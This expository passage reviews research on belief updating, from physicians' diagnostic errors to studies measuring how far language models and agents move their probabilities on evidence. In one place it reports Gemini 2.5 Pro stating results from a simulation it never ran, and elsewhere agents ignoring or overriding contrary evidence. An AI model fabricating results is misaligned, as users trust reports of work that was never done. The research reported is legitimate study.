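Psychologists have found similar patterns in tasks that require no medical knowledge. In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), Ward Edwards describes two bags of poker chips, one 70 percent red and 30 percent blue, the other the reverse. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, putting each back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue.

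Each red chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red bag, and each blue chip is 7/3 times as likely to come from the other. The four blues cancel four of the reds, and the remaining four reds give a likelihood ratio of (7/3)⁴, or about 30. The probability that this is the mostly red bag is therefore 97 percent. People typically answer between 70 and 80 percent. In log-odds, that is only about a quarter to two-fifths of the correct update.

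The contents of the bags fix the likelihoods here, so nobody can dispute them. But if people suspect that the draws are not random, the kind of distrust that Noor and Yang model could still explain part of the shortfall. People also sometimes update too much. Newman-Toker's list of physicians' biases includes base-rate neglect, in which a physician ignores how common a disease is and so can update much too far on a single striking result.

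In Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Even readers who remembered the correction still drew on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less when the messages also gave another cause, such as arson.

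This suggests that people keep using a refuted explanation partly because they have nothing to replace it with. In the failed backup example, only the log line supplies another cause. Based on Johnson and Seifert's evidence, a person who saw only the login would find the password theory harder to drop, even if the login were as strong as the log line as evidence against it.

### Is premature closure the real cause?

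Graber and colleagues knew that every case they reviewed had ended in an error, which may have affected how they judged the doctors' reasoning. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight cases each and identify the biases in the doctors' reasoning. The physicians could not agree on which biases were present, and they identified twice as many when the outcome implied the diagnosis was wrong. A reviewer who knows a patient had cancer can easily see a doctor's decision to stop testing as premature, but might have called the same decision efficient if the patient had been well.

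A second objection is that the underlying problem may be a lack of knowledge. A physician who has never learned that a disease can cause a symptom will not consider that disease when the symptom appears, and a reviewer will see this as premature closure. Norman, Monteiro and colleagues point out in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) that much of the evidence for biases comes from psychology undergraduates answering questions that need no expertise. Researchers can induce biases in experiments, but it is not well established how many real diagnostic errors these biases cause.

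Two studies tried to separate the causes by recording physicians' and students' reasons as they worked. In *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) gave 88 students eight simulated cases each, tracked which results they looked at, and asked them to explain every diagnosis. The students got 304 of 704 diagnoses wrong. The researchers attributed 24 percent of the errors to poor skills, such as misreading an X-ray, 16 percent to inadequate knowledge, and only 10 percent to premature closure. They suggested that Graber's team, which had less information about the physicians' reasoning, may have mistaken some gaps in knowledge for other faults.

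Practicing physicians made a different mix of errors. In Frey, Braun and colleagues (2023), *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, 24 physicians made 52 errors on simulated cases of hormonal disease. Premature closure accounted for 17 percent and lack of knowledge for 15 percent. The most common error, at 23 percent, was mistaking the disease for a related or more familiar one. One physician diagnosed migraine without opening any of the laboratory results or scans. Collecting the physicians' reasons at the time reduces hindsight bias, but the people who classified the errors still knew the diagnoses were wrong. They also had to assign each error a single cause, although errors often have several.

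*Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), a reply to Norman and colleagues, argues for teaching clinicians about biases. It points out that clinical reasoning is fast, seldom recorded, and sometimes hidden even from the clinician. That would help explain why reviewers disagree about biases, but it also makes the reviewers' labels a poor way to settle the argument.

Kostopoulou's experiments are a stronger reply, because they don't depend on anyone labeling an error afterward. The researchers randomly assigned the diagnosis each physician was steered toward, so the groups should have had about the same knowledge. Any difference in how the groups rated a neutral finding must have come from the steering. Knowledge may still determine who is susceptible. Al Essa and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which biasing information had no effect on physicians who knew which findings distinguish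 diseases that look alike.

### What trials of remedies achieved

According to Norman and colleagues, teaching physicians to notice their biases doesn't reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganize what they know has small but consistent benefits. The training may fail because physicians are unlikely to spot their own biases while treating a patient, given that in Zwaan's results they could not agree on the biases in a written case.

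Another approach is to make physicians reconsider a particular diagnosis. In Bass, Geddes and colleagues (2013), *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses*, nine kidney specialists and six trainees gave a first diagnosis from a brief description of each case. They then received the rest of the information and instructions to analyze it in one of two structured ways. One was to list the findings that fitted each possible diagnosis, those that didn't, and those that were missing. Accuracy rose from 31 to 66 percent among the specialists and from 40 to 70 percent among the trainees.

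The structured analysis may explain little of the improvement, because the physicians also had new information and no group received that information without the instructions. The experiment is more useful as evidence about updating. Physicians who had committed to a diagnosis changed it 35 percent of the time, nearly always from a wrong diagnosis to a right one. About a third of the final diagnoses were still wrong, even though the information was sufficient to reach the right one.

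Ely, Graber and Croskerry argue that a general checklist could make physicians pause to reflect, and that a specific one could make them consider diseases they must not miss. Trials have tested a similar aid, software that suggests possible diagnoses at the start of a consultation. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) found that these suggestions helped family doctors diagnose simulated patients more accurately. Two other studies by the same group also found gains in accuracy, without significantly longer consultations or more tests.

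It isn't clear that the suggestions work by making physicians more willing to change their minds. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) asked 194 family physicians for a first diagnosis in each of two cases, showed them a list of possible diagnoses in one of the cases, and then gave them more information. The physicians changed their diagnosis 50 percent of the time with the list and 47 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The list may have been less useful than suggestions at the start because the physicians had already committed to a diagnosis when they saw it. Kourtidis and colleagues also say that physicians may become more confident in their own diagnosis when they see it on a list.

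Initial certainty had a clearer effect, with each additional point on a ten-point scale cutting the odds of a change by about a fifth. Bayes' rule requires some of this effect, since people who start out surer need stronger evidence to change their mind, and the new information in these cases was ambiguous. Certainty becomes a problem when it is unrelated to being right. In Frey's study, the physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 for both correct and incorrect diagnoses.

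### When to stop considering alternatives

Newman-Toker recommends a "diagnostic time out", in which a physician pauses before acting and asks why the illness can't be something else. When a diagnosis is still unclear, a physician can record it as "not yet diagnosed". This is sensible advice for someone who tends to stop considering alternatives too early. The vasculitis patient's doctors had a reasonable alternative diagnosis and should have returned to it when the scans worsened.

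A leftover caveat is the opposite fault, in which the assistant keeps raising an explanation after the evidence has ruled it out. In the backup example, the user has just logged in with the password, which is a good reason to rule it out. An assistant with standing instructions to name alternatives would still have to mention something, and the password is the most obvious candidate. Advice that would have helped the vasculitis patient could therefore make this assistant's reply worse, though it could help an assistant that still considers the password the most likely cause.

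Medical research offers less evidence about doctors who keep testing for a disease after ruling it out, partly because of how researchers find errors. An autopsy can reveal a disease that a doctor missed, but it will rarely reveal this continued testing. Such testing has downsides too, and Newman-Toker criticizes the vasculitis patient's first scan, a CT scan, on similar grounds, because his doctors would have needed a more detailed MRI scan whatever it showed.

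Newman-Toker suggests that physicians attach a level of certainty to every diagnosis, which would help with both faults. The level can be a percentage or a word, from "speculative" (1 to 10 percent) to "confirmed" (above 99 percent). Writing "possible" in the chart would have reminded the vasculitis patient's doctors that their diagnosis was unproven. In the case of the failed backup, a level of certainty would show that the password theory had become too unlikely to be worth checking again.

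## How far models' probabilities move

Researchers can get a number for a language model's certainty, like the one Newman-Toker recommends for diagnoses, before and after each piece of evidence. Working out what the second number should have been is harder. Some researchers calculate it from the model's own likelihoods, some invent simple scenarios in which they set the likelihoods, and some compare the model's probabilities with what turned out to be true. They have found models that make less than half of the warranted update, models that match Bayes' rule almost exactly, and models that update too far.

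### Checking a model against its own likelihoods

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) took every number from the tested model's token probabilities. One of their passages opens with a remark about literary styles and ends "My favourite author is", followed by either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare. The evidence is a sentence inserted before the ending, such as "I prefer reading social observers." They measured the probability of each author with and without that sentence, and the probability of the sentence given each author.

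For two options c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, they compare two quantities:

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

Under Bayes' rule, evidence should move a model's log-odds by the log of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between this expected update and the observed change in log-odds. Imran and colleagues calculated it over 6,460 combinations of options, evidence and opening remarks.

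A high coefficient means that stronger evidence reliably produces larger changes, but those changes can still be too small. A model that always moved half as far as it should would score a perfect 1. Imran and colleagues therefore also measure the slope of observed updates against expected ones. A slope of 1 is a full update, and a slope of 0.5 is half the expected change in log-odds.

They tested pretrained models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained further as assistants. The coefficient rose with size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The slope was below 1 for every model and ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 among the ten models whose slopes they list. In the backup example, a full update would lower the probability of an expired password from 80 percent to 1 percent. A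 slope of 0.48 would lower it only to 18 percent, and a slope of 0.30 only to about 41 percent.

Imran and colleagues say it is unclear why every model under-updated. They noticed that the slope was lower when the evidence sentence was less probable, and their evidence sentences were far less probable than the names they were evidence about. This could flatten the slope even for a model that updates fully. A sentence's probability depends on its phrasing as well as its meaning, which adds noise to the expected updates. Because the expected updates are on the horizontal axis, this noise makes the fitted line flatter. If all the scatter came from such noise, the best model's true slope would be about 0.87 (the measured slope divided by the square of the correlation). The model could therefore fall short of a full update by anywhere from about an eighth to a half.

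Like Atwell and colleagues' test, the coefficient measures whether a model is consistent, not whether its likelihoods are right.

### When the starting belief predicts the change

Another test needs no likelihoods at all. Because a Bayesian's current probability is already the average of those that might replace it, the starting belief should not predict, across many questions, which way the belief will move. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measure departures from it by fitting a straight line:

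later belief − starting belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief + error

The Martingale Score, M, is the estimate of β₁. With b for the starting beliefs and Δb for the changes, the usual least-squares formula gives

M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean b)²

Suppose M is 0.1 and beliefs that start at 50 percent stay there on average. Beliefs that start at 90 percent then rise by 4 points on average, and those that start at 10 percent fall by 4. A single belief can reasonably grow stronger, because the evidence may support it. But if beliefs on both sides of 50 percent usually move further from it, a pattern called entrenchment, someone who knew only the starting beliefs could bet profitably on the changes.

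He and colleagues tested six models on questions about future events from forecasting sites, disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated copies of themselves. Another model, usually GPT-4o, scored the belief expressed in the text at each step on a scale from 0 to 1.

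With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for disputed opinions. Each figure covers a single step of reasoning, so the effect can build up over a long answer. DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model tested, had some of the lowest values of M, but they were positive in all three subjects.

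Instructions made surprisingly little difference. M averaged 0.082 when the prompt told the model to favor its initial view, 0.075 with no such prompt, and 0.072 when the prompt encouraged critical thinking, with overlapping margins of error. Most debate scores in forecasting were slightly negative and none was reliably different from zero, but all 18 in paper reviews were positive.

In forecasting, greater entrenchment was associated with worse predictions. He and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 or 0). Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. On their fitted line for step-by-step forecasting, the Brier score was slightly better than 0.25 at an M of zero and worse than 0.25 at an M of 0.04. They compared different models and prompts, so the result doesn't prove that entrenchment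 caused the errors. They also concede that they did not establish the link for paper reviews, where the official decisions are unreliable.

Random errors by the scoring model can't explain the positive results, because a starting score that is too high by accident tends to fall afterwards, which pushes M below zero. But writing style could explain some of them. If models open with a hedged sentence and finish with a firm one, the scorer will record beliefs moving away from the middle even if nothing else has changed.

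M also fails to detect some errors. A model that ignored all evidence would get a perfect score of zero because its belief would never change. A model with sound starting beliefs that always moved its probability half as far as it should would also score zero. He et al. studied models as they reason and left the models' response to newly found evidence for later work. Their results suggest that an assistant may reason itself into more confidence in the password theory before the log line arrives, but they don't show how it will respond to the log line.

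### Tasks with a known answer

Edwards's bags of poker chips let him calculate the right answer exactly, and Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, modeled their tests on that kind of experiment. In one, a model sees 100 flips of a biased coin, one per turn, and predicts the next flip after each. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct probability of heads is

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

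After 75 heads in 100 flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is 76/102, or about 75 percent, if every bias of the coin was equally likely at the start. One study tested seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, and read their probabilities directly from the answer tokens, so the models could not reason first. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while the larger ones often overshot toward 0 or 100.

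The overshooting may partly reflect the prompt, which asks the model to predict the next flip. The best single prediction for a coin that lands heads 75 percent of the time is heads, so a model that put nearly all its probability on the word "heads" could be confident in its best guess without overestimating the coin's bias.

As a control, Samanta and colleagues also gave the models the same flips all at once in a new prompt. The smaller models' probabilities differed visibly between the two formats. The difference shrank with model size, but the larger models were still miscalibrated. Turn-by-turn delivery therefore explains some of the error in small models and less of it in large ones.

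Gupta, Corona and colleagues got more favorable results from similar experiments in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models broadly followed Bayes' rule as flips accumulated, and that most of the error came from poor starting beliefs. The flips also influenced the models more than explicit instructions about the coin's bias did.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, used two tasks more complex than the coin task and tested some of the same models with their reasoning mode on and off. One task was the game 20 Questions, in which the model asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 40 animals without being told which animals were on the list. No one can write down the true likelihood of every answer for every animal, so the researchers asked the model for its own likelihoods and calculated the probabilities they implied. Like the Bayesian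 Coherence Coefficient, this method measures consistency.

The other task, ProteinWorld, has an external right answer. The researchers generate eight fictional proteins, each with its own distribution of invented properties, and six experiments that measure those properties. The prompt gives the model all the distributions, a starting probability for each protein and every result so far. The model states a new probability for each protein. Because the names and numbers are made up, it can't have memorized the answer.

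For both tasks, Filbry and colleagues measure how far the model's probabilities are from an ideal reasoner's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ (ideal probability) × log (ideal probability / model's probability)

The sum runs over all hypotheses. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match, and it grows quickly if the model nearly rules out a hypothesis that the ideal reasoner still considers possible.

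Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged substantially after only a few experiments. The probability they gave to the true answer eventually fell more than 30 percentage points behind that of an ideal reasoner that chose its own experiments. With reasoning, three open models from 2026 did far better. On the simpler version of ProteinWorld, their divergence stayed close to zero however many experiments they had seen, and Gemma 4 31B kept up with the ideal reasoner throughout. In 20 Questions, all three improved, and Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

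In one example, four proteins start out equally likely, and one measurement gives −1.47. Under the distributions in the prompt, this result is 29 times more likely for Xylocorein than for Nebulase, and more than ten million times more likely than for either of the other two proteins.

| Protein | Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xylocorein | 64.3% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
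| Nebulase | 35.7% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Thalassogen | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cryovitin | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Even without reasoning, the model dropped the two proteins that the measurement ruled out, but it made only about a sixth of the correct log-odds update between the remaining two. With reasoning, it calculated each likelihood and combined them correctly. Like every model that Filbry and colleagues inspected, it then rechecked its work at length, sometimes for thousands of tokens.

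In the harder version of ProteinWorld, no formula gives the likelihoods, so the solver has to estimate them by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for simulation, but without a way to run code, it reported made-up results from a simulation it had never run. In one case it gave 85 percent to a protein whose correct probability was 26 percent. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it gave two proteins a probability of zero, although their correct probabilities were 16 and 26 percent. Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero, so no later evidence could have corrected these two estimates. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation, and its estimate for every protein was within about 1.5 percentage points of the correct probability.

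The models are impressive at calculating updates, but this is weaker evidence about whether they would give up an earlier answer. They receive the rules and the full list of results each time, so they can work out the probabilities from the beginning without deciding what to do about a diagnosis they have already defended.

### When nobody states how strong the evidence is

A user who pastes a log line doesn't say how likely that line would be under each possible cause. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) studied this more realistic case in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, using published biological data. A typical hypothesis is that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a particular cancer cell line. The model sees up to 16 results from related experiments on other drugs, genes or cells, and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. The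 researchers know the answer from an experiment whose result they withhold from the model.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested at high reasoning effort, would each rank a true hypothesis above a false one about three times in four. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the score from always answering 50 percent, mainly because the probabilities they stated were too low.

To separate the updates from the starting beliefs, Igoe and colleagues compared how far each result moved a model's log-odds with how much more likely the hypothesis then was to be true. They summarize the comparison as a slope. A slope of 1 means the updates are the right size, and a slope below 1 means they are too large, the reverse of the slope that Imran and colleagues use. At 0.5, for example, a result that made the model multiply its odds by ten would justify multiplying them by only about three.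 Igoe and colleagues found slopes below 1, so the models over-updated. The models also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across the whole genome, which were only indirectly relevant, and too little to results from other drugs that work in the same way.

Some of this over-updating may be random variation. If a model's stated probability varies slightly between readings of the same evidence, its changes will be larger than the evidence justifies even if it has no general tendency to overreact. A user who relies on those changes would still be worse off.

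*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gives a more extreme example. It describes a system that searches datasets for results that surprise a language model, measuring the model's belief in a hypothesis before and after each experiment. A note added in February 2026 explains why the researchers use a formula to combine the model's initial answers with its answers after seeing the evidence, instead of leaving this to the model. GPT-4o gave the hypothesis "Health is a strong predictor of lifespan" a probability of 0.96. When the researchers put 25 supporting and 25 contradicting statements in the prompt, the probability fell to 0.51, while their formula gave 0.74. They conclude that the 0.51 reflected only the evidence in the prompt and not the model's prior.

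A probability of 0.51 is too low if the 50 statements cancel out exactly, because their combined likelihood ratio is then 1 and the probability should stay at 0.96. In that case, the explicit formula also changes the probability far too much. But if health were a strong predictor of lifespan, 25 sound facts against it would be surprising, so the 50 statements together could be evidence against the hypothesis.

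A different way to model the case is to treat the belief as an estimated rate, like the bias of a coin. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) gives a formula for such estimates in which the starting belief counts as a certain number of earlier observations. If the prior is worth w observations and the new evidence is evenly split, then

new belief = (0.96 × w + 25) / (w + 50)

When w is about 1, the new belief is 0.51, so GPT-4o's answer would be right for someone whose initial view was based on almost no evidence. When w is about 55, the new belief is 0.74. Agarwal and colleagues' formula gives a similar answer because it uses the same number of samples from the model before and after the evidence, and so weights the two sets about equally. The weighting is a design choice, and their note later makes it adjustable.

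The test therefore shows that GPT-4o moved a long way on evenly divided evidence, but not how far it should have moved. It covers only a single example and one older model that does not reason before answering. The starting figure of 0.96 may be inflated, because the system originally estimated beliefs by asking the model "true or false" many times and counting the answers. According to the same note, a moderate leaning can look like near certainty when the model has only those two options.

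### Training on a Bayesian's guesses

Training on better examples might correct poor updating. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using a simulated flight-booking assistant. In each of five rounds, the assistant sees three flights and recommends one, and the user then reveals which they prefer. The user might care about price, duration, stops or departure time, and the assistant has to infer this from their choices. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for a simple program, the Bayesian Assistant, to keep an exact probability for each.

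After each round, the researchers tested the assistant on 100 new sets of flights. The Bayesian Assistant's accuracy rose from 58 percent after the first round to 81 percent after the fifth. Most language models barely improved after the first round, even when the researchers prompted them to reason step by step or extended the conversation to 30 rounds. Human volunteers improved more than most of the models but also fell well short of the Bayesian Assistant.

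Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on example conversations. In one version, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, the examples came from the Bayesian Assistant, which often guessed wrong in early rounds. The table shows each model's accuracy after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
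|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

Training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses worked better than training on the right answers, even though many of the guesses were wrong. In the first round, the correct answer depends on preferences that the user has not yet revealed, so a model can't learn to infer it from the conversation. The Bayesian Assistant's guess always follows from what the user has revealed so far. After training on those guesses, the models made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant about 80 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for picking at random.

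The improvement also carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping among real products, for which the researchers had no exact Bayesian solution. This makes it less likely that the models had only memorized facts about flights. But all these tasks involve inferring someone's tastes from their choices, which is quite different from diagnosing a fault, and none requires the assistant to retract an explanation.

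Igoe and colleagues trained an open model differently, rewarding it for accurate probabilities. This greatly improved its calibration, or how well its stated probabilities matched how often the hypotheses were true. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, the calibration carried over but the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones did not. Training may therefore teach a model how confident to be in general without teaching it what a particular result means.

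### Why the results differ

The studies vary in several ways at once, so no single difference between them can explain the split.

| Study | Models | Reasoning before answering | Source of the likelihoods | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imran and colleagues | Pretrained models up to 15 billion parameters | No | The model itself | Under-updating |
| Samanta and colleagues, coin flips | Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 | No | Fixed by the task | Small models under-update, larger ones often over-update |
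| Qiu and colleagues, before training | Models from 2024 and 2025 | Prompted in some tests | Implied by the user's choices | Little updating after the first round |
| Filbry and colleagues, simple ProteinWorld | Open models from 2024 to 2026 | No | Stated in the prompt | Inaccurate updates |
| Filbry and colleagues, simple ProteinWorld | Open models from 2026 | Yes | Stated in the prompt | Nearly exact updates |
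| Igoe and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Left to the model's judgment | Over-updating |

The evidence is strongest for reasoning, because Filbry and colleagues switched it on and off in the same models and changed nothing else. But in ProteinWorld, reasoning mostly helped with arithmetic. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned at length and still misjudged how much weight to give biological results. When Igoe and colleagues trained one version of their model to reason first and another to answer immediately, the second did slightly better.

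This suggests that the other half of the explanation is how well a model estimates likelihoods. A reasoning model can usually update correctly if it is given the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis. If it has to estimate those probabilities, its mistakes will carry through to the answer even when its arithmetic is right. The improvement in 20 Questions doesn't contradict this, because that task treats the model's own likelihoods as correct. Models also seem to be bad at directly stating how strong evidence is. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), asking a model for a log-likelihood ratio in a single step produced inflated numbers that often had the wrong sign. Asking for two separate scores, one for each outcome, worked better.

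A model's generation matters less than one might expect. Without reasoning, the newer models in ProteinWorld often identified the most likely protein but gave it the wrong probability, while weaker models did no better than chance at identifying it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the most recent models in any of these studies, and stronger ones were available by December 2026. Those stronger models should handle ProteinWorld's arithmetic easily, since an open model with 31 billion parameters already does. It is not known whether they are better at judging the strength of evidence that comes without numbers.

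Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers obtain the probabilities. Filbry and colleagues asked models for the probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating passing different thresholds, and checked whether the answers were consistent. When they asked about each event in a separate conversation, most sets of answers broke the basic rule of probability being tested, for nearly every model and rule. When they asked within one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10 percent of cases and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of 30. Imran and colleagues measured priors, likelihoods and posteriors in separate contexts, so some of the mismatch they found may come from comparing answers that the model gave without seeing its others.

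Errors in judging the strength of evidence should matter less when the evidence is decisive, because a wide range of likelihood ratios leads to the same reply. Under-updating by half would be enough to keep the password theory plausible, but the evidence for shortfalls that large comes from models answering without reasoning. So if a recent reasoning model still gives the password as the cause after reading the log line and the login report, a general tendency to under-update is unlikely to be the reason. It is more likely that the model misinterpreted the evidence or was influenced by something else in the conversation, such as its own first answer.

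## Whether agents use the results they collect

In most of the experiments on probabilities, the researchers gave the model the evidence and asked what it now believed. An agent, a model that runs tools in a loop until it finishes a task, has to collect the evidence itself, and it can go wrong before it weighs any of it. In the backup example, an agent with access to the server might check the disk, see that it is full, and then reset the password as it had already planned, without weighing what it had found.

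### Tracing what agents did with their results

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks from eight scientific domains. Four domains mostly required carrying out a known procedure, such as simulating molecules or operating an atomic force microscope. Three required the agent to infer something hidden: a molecule's structure from its spectra, the ions in a solution, or the layout of a resistor circuit. The eighth, planning how to synthesize a molecule, fell in between. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, and each ran inside two simple control programs. One, ReAct, has the agent write out its reasoning alongside its tool calls.

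To study that reasoning, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn a sample of the ReAct transcripts, apparently 626 of them, into graphs. It labeled the steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments about evidence and so on, and drew arrows between them, for example from a test to its result, from a result to a hypothesis it contradicted, or from a hypothesis to the one that replaced it. Every label and arrow needed a supporting quotation. A result with no outgoing arrow is one the agent collected but never used.

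In 68 percent of the runs, the agent collected at least one result that it never used. In 71 percent, it never revised a hypothesis, and in only 26 percent did it revise one in response to evidence against it. In 7 percent, it used several independent tests to check the same hypothesis.

In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a compound with 18 carbon atoms. It asked for a list of possible structures and got 20, including the right one. The agent wrote that it was looking back at the list, but then tested a compound with 16 carbon atoms, which could not have been on it. In another run, it proposed an isopropyl ester, simulated the spectrum, and found a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three. It wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester," but then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer because simulations can have errors. Simulation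 error could not explain the six hydrogen atoms, because that number follows from the proposed structure.

### What the percentages measure

A run counts toward the 68 percent if it contains at least one unused result, so the figure does not mean that agents ignored 68 percent of their evidence. Longer runs have more chances to include one, and some results aren't worth using. The rate was highest (82 percent) in the procedural domains, where agents performed best, and lowest (60 percent) in the domains that required testing hypotheses.

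The 26 percent is likewise a share of all runs, including those in which the agent never met evidence against its hypothesis and so had no reason to revise it. A more informative comparison is between how often agents revised a hypothesis and how often they left a contradiction unresolved, although both can happen in one run.

| Share of runs in which the agent... | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
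|---|---|---|---|
| left a result unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| revised one after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis in nearly twice as many runs as those in which it left a contradiction unresolved, while GPT-4o did each about equally often. Claude also called the most tools, which may help explain its high rate of unused results. The per-model figures are less reliable than the overall ones, because a passage in the same appendix says that Claude revised after contrary evidence 4 percent of the time and GPT-4o 1 percent.

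Three experts checked 25 of the graphs and agreed with the labeling model 95.7 percent of the time. But they appear to have graded the arrows the model drew, and the count of unused results depends on the arrows it left out. The model was told to omit an arrow when uncertain. It also read each transcript in windows of 20 messages, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later. And an agent can update without writing anything that the model could label. Each of these problems would make agents look less responsive than they were.

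### Giving agents a good start

Ríos-García and colleagues also started new runs with part of an earlier run, including its reasoning and tool calls, and let the agent continue from there. When the task was building a machine-learning model, the first one or two steps of a successful run were enough to raise the success rate. When the task was determining structures, identifying ions or planning syntheses, agents improved only when given all but the last one or two steps of a successful run, which left them little to work out.

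When agents continued from a replay of a nearly complete failed run, their success rate fell to 12 percent or less in the structure and ion tasks. The researchers conclude that agents anchor on earlier mistakes. That is plausible, but in the ion task the replay also repeated the experiments, so a failed run may have used up much of a limited sample. Because the experiment measured only whether agents succeeded, it can't show whether good early reasoning made them use later evidence better.

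### Agents that react too strongly

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*. In one of their tasks, a model looks for the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst), base, solvent, concentration and temperature. The model proposes five experiments in each of ten rounds, and the researchers look up the outcomes in published data. Every prompt lists all the results so far. The researchers tested five models with reasoning on: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7.

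They estimated each model's beliefs in two ways. For stated beliefs, GPT-5-mini read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each option, such as a ligand, being part of the best combination. For beliefs shown in action, they counted how often each option appeared in the proposed batch and mixed those frequencies with a uniform distribution so that no option had zero probability. Either method alone could mislead, because a model's written reasoning may omit what drives its choices, and a model may try a new ligand to explore more options without changing its beliefs about the old one. But the two estimates agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

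To judge the updates, the researchers used He and colleagues' martingale test and a second test that compares how far beliefs travel with how much uncertainty they remove. If pᵢ is the probability of option i, then for each round

movement = Σ (new pᵢ − old pᵢ)²

uncertainty = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

For a Bayesian, total movement equals the total fall in uncertainty, on average. Suppose there are two ligands and a model's beliefs go from 50–50 to 90–10. The movement is 0.32, and uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.18. If the model then swings back to 50–50, total movement is 0.64 but uncertainty is back at 0.5. One such swing could be bad luck. A model whose beliefs keep swinging like this is reacting too strongly to evidence that doesn't hold up.

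In both tests, all five models over-updated and none showed entrenchment. The result held on every dataset Akke and colleagues could test, whether the prompt named the chemicals or disguised them as unrelated objects such as cars and birds. The first update was about three times as large as later ones. Random errors in measuring the models' beliefs can look like over-updating, as with He and colleagues' scores, so Akke and colleagues derived a correction. It removed nearly all the false signal in a test on a simulated Bayesian. The language models still over-updated after the correction, but the correction assumes that errors in different rounds are unrelated.

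The models also kept proposing experiments close to those already listed in the prompt, even though 92 percent of their reasoning traces mentioned exploring. They explored more widely when the researchers removed the list and let them consult only a statistical tool fitted to the same data. This tendency to stay close to listed experiments may explain a result from Gupta and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the coin-flip experiments. They found that models chose experiments no worse when the outcomes were randomly shuffled. Shuffling the outcomes leaves the same experiments in the prompt, so a model that stays close to them may search in much the same way. Gupta and colleagues concluded instead that the models were insensitive to feedback.

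### Updates that shrink over many rounds

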